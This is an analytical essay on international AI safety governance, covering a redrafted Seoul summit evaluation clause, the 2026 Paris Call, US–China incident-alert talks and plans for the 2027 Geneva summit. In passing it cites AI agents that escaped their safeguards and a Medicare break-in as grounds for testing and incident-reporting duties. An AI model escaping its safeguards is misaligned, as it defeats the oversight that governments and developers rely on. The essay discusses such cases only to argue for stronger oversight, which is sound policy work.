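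### Rewriting one Seoul clause

The easiest clause to start from is the Seoul ministers' recognition of their "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of frontier models developed in their jurisdictions, "where those models or systems could pose severe risks". It already partly specifies the actor and the condition. The numbers and dates below are only examples.

The first change is for each government with a frontier developer in its jurisdiction to name one authority responsible for ensuring that evaluations happen, rather than promoting them. This would be difficult within government, because one ministry would gain power in an area that others guard and would take the blame when something went wrong. Britain's technology department has said that it doesn't set thresholds in other departments' areas. The authority would also need legal power over developers, so most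 governments would have to pass new legislation after the summit.

The phrase "could pose severe risks" needs a trigger that an outsider can measure. The simplest is computing power, for example 10^26 training operations, the figure in a since-rescinded US executive order. Computing power is a poor measure of danger, but here it would only decide which models get tested, much as flight hours decide when mechanics inspect an engine mount. A second trigger could catch smaller models that have escaped their safeguards, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026. A measurable trigger makes clear exactly which companies a government has agreed to burden. Most of them would be American, so the US would take on a duty that would barely affect many other signatories. Developers would also resist covering models that they use only internally.

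The clause needs one deadline for the government to have its authority running and another for each model to be tested, before the developer uses or releases it. A fixed date lets the public see when a deadline has been missed, but it may fall after an election and so commit a government that never signed. A shorter deadline avoids that problem but may leave too little time to pass a law.

Under the reporting duty, developers would tell the authority about a serious incident within 72 hours of discovering it, and the authority would tell the other signatories within a week. OpenAI took about four weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare break-in after finding out about it. Companies would have to admit failures before they understood them, and governments would have to describe security weaknesses to countries they don't entirely trust. The clause could let an authority hold back technical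 details until the weakness is fixed, as long as it reports that the incident happened.

The network of safety institutes could check each government's record and publish the results before every summit. The institutes would need staff to do this, and each would have to leave the review of its own government to institutes in other countries. China and India aren't members, and the US, which rejects global governance of AI, might well object to being graded.

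The agreed response is the most burdensome part for signatories. Within a country, the authority would block any untested model. Governments can't punish each other, but each controls its own market, so if one let an untested model through, the others could require their own test before the company sold it to their citizens. Each signatory would have to accept that its hospitals and businesses might wait for a model that foreign competitors already had, and that the developer's home government might retaliate over trade. A small country acting alone would probably lose access to the model, so this response is credible only from a group of large markets.

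With all six additions, the clause would read:

> Each government with a frontier developer in its jurisdiction will name one responsible authority by 1 January 2028. The authority will ensure that independent evaluators test every model trained with more than 10^26 operations before the developer uses or releases it, and every model that has escaped its safeguards before the developer uses it again. Developers will report serious incidents to the authority within 72 hours of discovery, and the authority will inform the other governments within seven days. The network of institutes will publish each government's record before every summit. The authority will block any untested model. If it does not, the other governments will require their own test before the model enters their markets.

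The rewritten clause passes the working test, but it covers only testing and doesn't say which results should keep a model off the market. The Seoul ministers left that question to their threshold plan, which produced nothing. An authority would at least learn the results, and each government would then decide on its own what to do about a bad result.

Many of the 27 Seoul governments would probably have refused to sign a declaration with these additions. A smaller group could still have adopted it alongside the general text, as some countries did with the voluntary joint commitments, called "gift baskets", at the Nuclear Security Summits. A government that would accept only some of the additions should probably start with the named authority and the incident reports. The company frameworks, which had named owners, fared better than the ministers' thresholds.

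### The Paris Call of November 2026

The newest text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), comes from outside the summit series. It came out of a meeting that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, held on 9 November 2026 with about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, mostly by video. The French presidency presents it as the first declaration to combine company commitments in support of a coordinated international response, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Companies had already made written commitments at Seoul, so the new element is that leading developers and governments signed the same text.

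The published copies differ on who signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), four civil society organisations and ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia). Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), posted a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK and leaves out Sakana AI.

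The text stayed open for signature, so three more governments may have joined overnight. But the nine governments on the Dutch list are exactly those whose leaders took part in the meeting, so the Dutch ministry may have mistaken attendees for signatories. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, still counted six governments on the evening of 10 November. The US, China, Google and Meta are on neither list, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting.

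The signatories' main commitments are to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with attention to cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, and to create a public repository. Keeping these commitments would give governments information about particular models, whereas the network of institutes has mostly exchanged testing methods.

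The second commitment, on responsibility, contains the clauses that come closest to constraints. Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". This covers the internal models that the Seoul ministers' sentence on frameworks left out. But the text doesn't specify when a developer must use the mechanism, or who will test that it works.

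The signatories also promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities", under the oversight of those authorities. This is the strongest clause because it assigns the checking to bodies that may have legal powers, but it adds little. Companies already have to comply with binding standards where a government has set them, and elsewhere the clause gives them nothing to comply with.

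The third commitment, on sharing information and early warning, has the weakest wording. Signatories "recognize the value" of classifying incidents the same way and reporting them promptly, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They also promise to offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels, which is the one promise here that outsiders could check.

The text sets no deadline or shared risk limits, creates no body and attaches no consequence to any of this. It gives the network of institutes a supporting role in making evaluation results comparable, but no role in checking anyone. Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA says the call lacks teeth. The text covers nearly the same subjects as the rewritten clause but leaves out most of the particulars.

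### Washington and Beijing

The US and China have been discussing something narrower, a way to warn each other about AI incidents. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) describes a system that would let either side flag incidents that threaten national security. Bessent proposed the idea to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. He left chip export controls out of the proposal, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

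Within a week, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

By mid-November the channel still wasn't working. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), Bessent described it as a plan in a speech on 10 November and said the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment. A few days later, VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the two sides were relying largely on direct contact between senior officials. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds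 Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements don't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

An alert channel needs less than a constraint does to work. The two governments would have to agree on which events require a warning and how quickly, and each would need somebody on duty to receive it. The US government depends largely on American companies to learn that something has happened, so without a domestic reporting duty, its warnings would be delayed whenever a company was slow to report. Each government also has reasons not to send a warning, since disclosing an incident can reveal both a weakness and a capability.

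The day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told reporters that the two were "going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody has explained what these would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them, or how they would apply. Trump also said at the summit that the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation", so any guardrails would probably be bilateral.

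The other promise is to keep humans involved in military decisions. The wording comes from a television interview with Bessent, and its scope changes as he speaks. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said AI shouldn't be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover a drone selecting a target, while the last might cover only the order that launches a campaign.

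According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes the promise. In its account, the Chinese foreign ministry said AI should remain under human control but didn't mention limits on military systems (Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The promise is broader than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons but much less firmly established.

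| Element | Rewritten Seoul clause | Paris Call: shutdown mechanisms | US–China incident channel | Shenzhen: humans in military decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actor | One named authority per country | Developers that signed | Both governments, no office named | Both governments |
| Trigger | 10^26 operations, or an escape from safeguards | None | "Serious" incidents, not defined | "Major" actions, not defined |
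| Deadline | 1 January 2028, and before each use or release | None | None public | None |
| Report | 72 hours, then seven days | None | The purpose of the channel, with no public time limit | None |
| Checker | Network of institutes | None | None | None |
| Response | Block the model, or test it abroad | None | None public | None |

The two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

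### Geneva, June 2027

The summit series resumes in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, published its outline for the summit on 12 August 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026). The outline focuses on AI as a driver of innovation and on the conditions for developing AI that people can trust. The responsible minister, Albert Rösti, wants to present Switzerland as a place for research and innovation.

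The budget is six million francs, which Blick (2026) calls modest next to earlier summits. Rösti wants a joint declaration that governments would develop further in the United Arab Emirates, the host for 2028. This is more continuity than the New Delhi endorsers arranged. Because the next host and year are known, the Geneva text could require governments to report in 2028 on what they had done. So far, the plan covers developing the text but not checking whether governments have kept to it.

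Switzerland will mainly invite the ministers responsible for AI instead of heads of state and government. This could help with the drafting, because the ministers' text was the more specific of the two at Seoul and ministers are closer to the officials who would do the work. But ministers are less able than leaders to commit their colleagues, and a national authority with power over developers would involve several ministries. Leaders' attention also seems to have made governments report on their nuclear security pledges.

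Members of all six parliamentary groups in the National Council, Switzerland's lower house, have put forward a motion, a proposal to instruct the government, that calls for more resources and an explicit target (Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*). They want the summit to focus on extreme risks and produce verifiable results instead of non-binding declarations of intent (Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l’IA*).

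After some hesitation, the Federal Council asked parliament to adopt the motion, according to a column in Inside IT by the Green politician Gerhard Andrey, one of the motion's sponsors. He also finds that the government now talks about the summit more ambitiously. But the government's support doesn't settle which results would count as verifiable. A published list of named authorities would count, but a well-attended conference would too, on a generous reading.

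### Proposals for reform and their critics

At the May 2026 workshop with Swiss officials, participants asked for a public register of commitments, some form of independent monitoring, and reviews midway between summits. Global Network Initiative reports that participants discussed several models, including the traffic-light ratings used to track countries' progress after the UN's periodic human rights reviews. One group imagined a permanent mechanism with annual reviews and named members, but thought a simple tracker might be a more achievable start. Another suggested that anyone proposing a session should state who would own any resulting commitment and how others would review it.

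The obvious objection is that this would add another bureaucracy to a field that already has the UN dialogue, the OECD and the network of institutes. The participants shared this worry, and the Latin American group named "summit proliferation" as a problem in itself. Two calls in the autumn of 2026 are an example. The Paris Call cites a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", apparently an appeal that leaders of more than twenty countries had made in September and that France did not sign (Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*). France hosted its own call seven weeks later.

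The objection applies more to a full secretariat than to a register, which needs very little staff. Swiss officials told the workshop that they were considering how to institutionalise the series. Leaving the register to each host would be cheapest, but a host that wanted to drop a subject could neglect the record of past promises about it. The Paris drafters did remove a promise to monitor the companies' commitments. It would be safer for an existing body, such as the OECD or the network, to keep the register.

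Andrey goes further. He wants Geneva to become the place where governments negotiate rules for the riskiest AI, as Basel is for banks. He also wants Switzerland's National Test Institute for Cybersecurity to become an independent tester whose findings are recognized internationally, as the Spiez Laboratory's are for chemical and biological agents. He argues that developers largely test their own models today, and that trust and lasting rules require independent measurement.

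The Spiez comparison is imperfect because a chemist can analyse a sample without the maker's help, but testing an unreleased model requires access from the developer. A Swiss laboratory has no authority over OpenAI or Google. It could still test models already on sale, and it could test unreleased ones if governments with authority over developers agreed to accept its results. The rewritten clause would create demand for the laboratory's tests, because it requires independent evaluators without requiring every country to build its own.

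Rösti told an industry forum in Bern that the state should do only as much as necessary, and that companies should set their own guidelines and standards for trustworthy AI. He argues that heavy regulation could stifle innovation and keep firms out of Switzerland, and that Swiss direct democracy can handle the risks without it. He also took the American labs' decisions to slow down as a good sign, because a company whose product causes serious damage also loses its reputation.

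Rösti's point about innovation is reasonable for most companies that use AI. It matters less for a clause with a high trigger, which would apply to a handful of developers and not to a Swiss hospital or start-up. The reputation argument depends on outsiders finding out what went wrong, and on the company being harmed by it before a competitor overtakes it. The Medicare break-in and Anthropic's abandoned pause give reason to doubt both. Companies might well behave as Rösti expects if they had to report incidents promptly, and they could still set most of their own standards.
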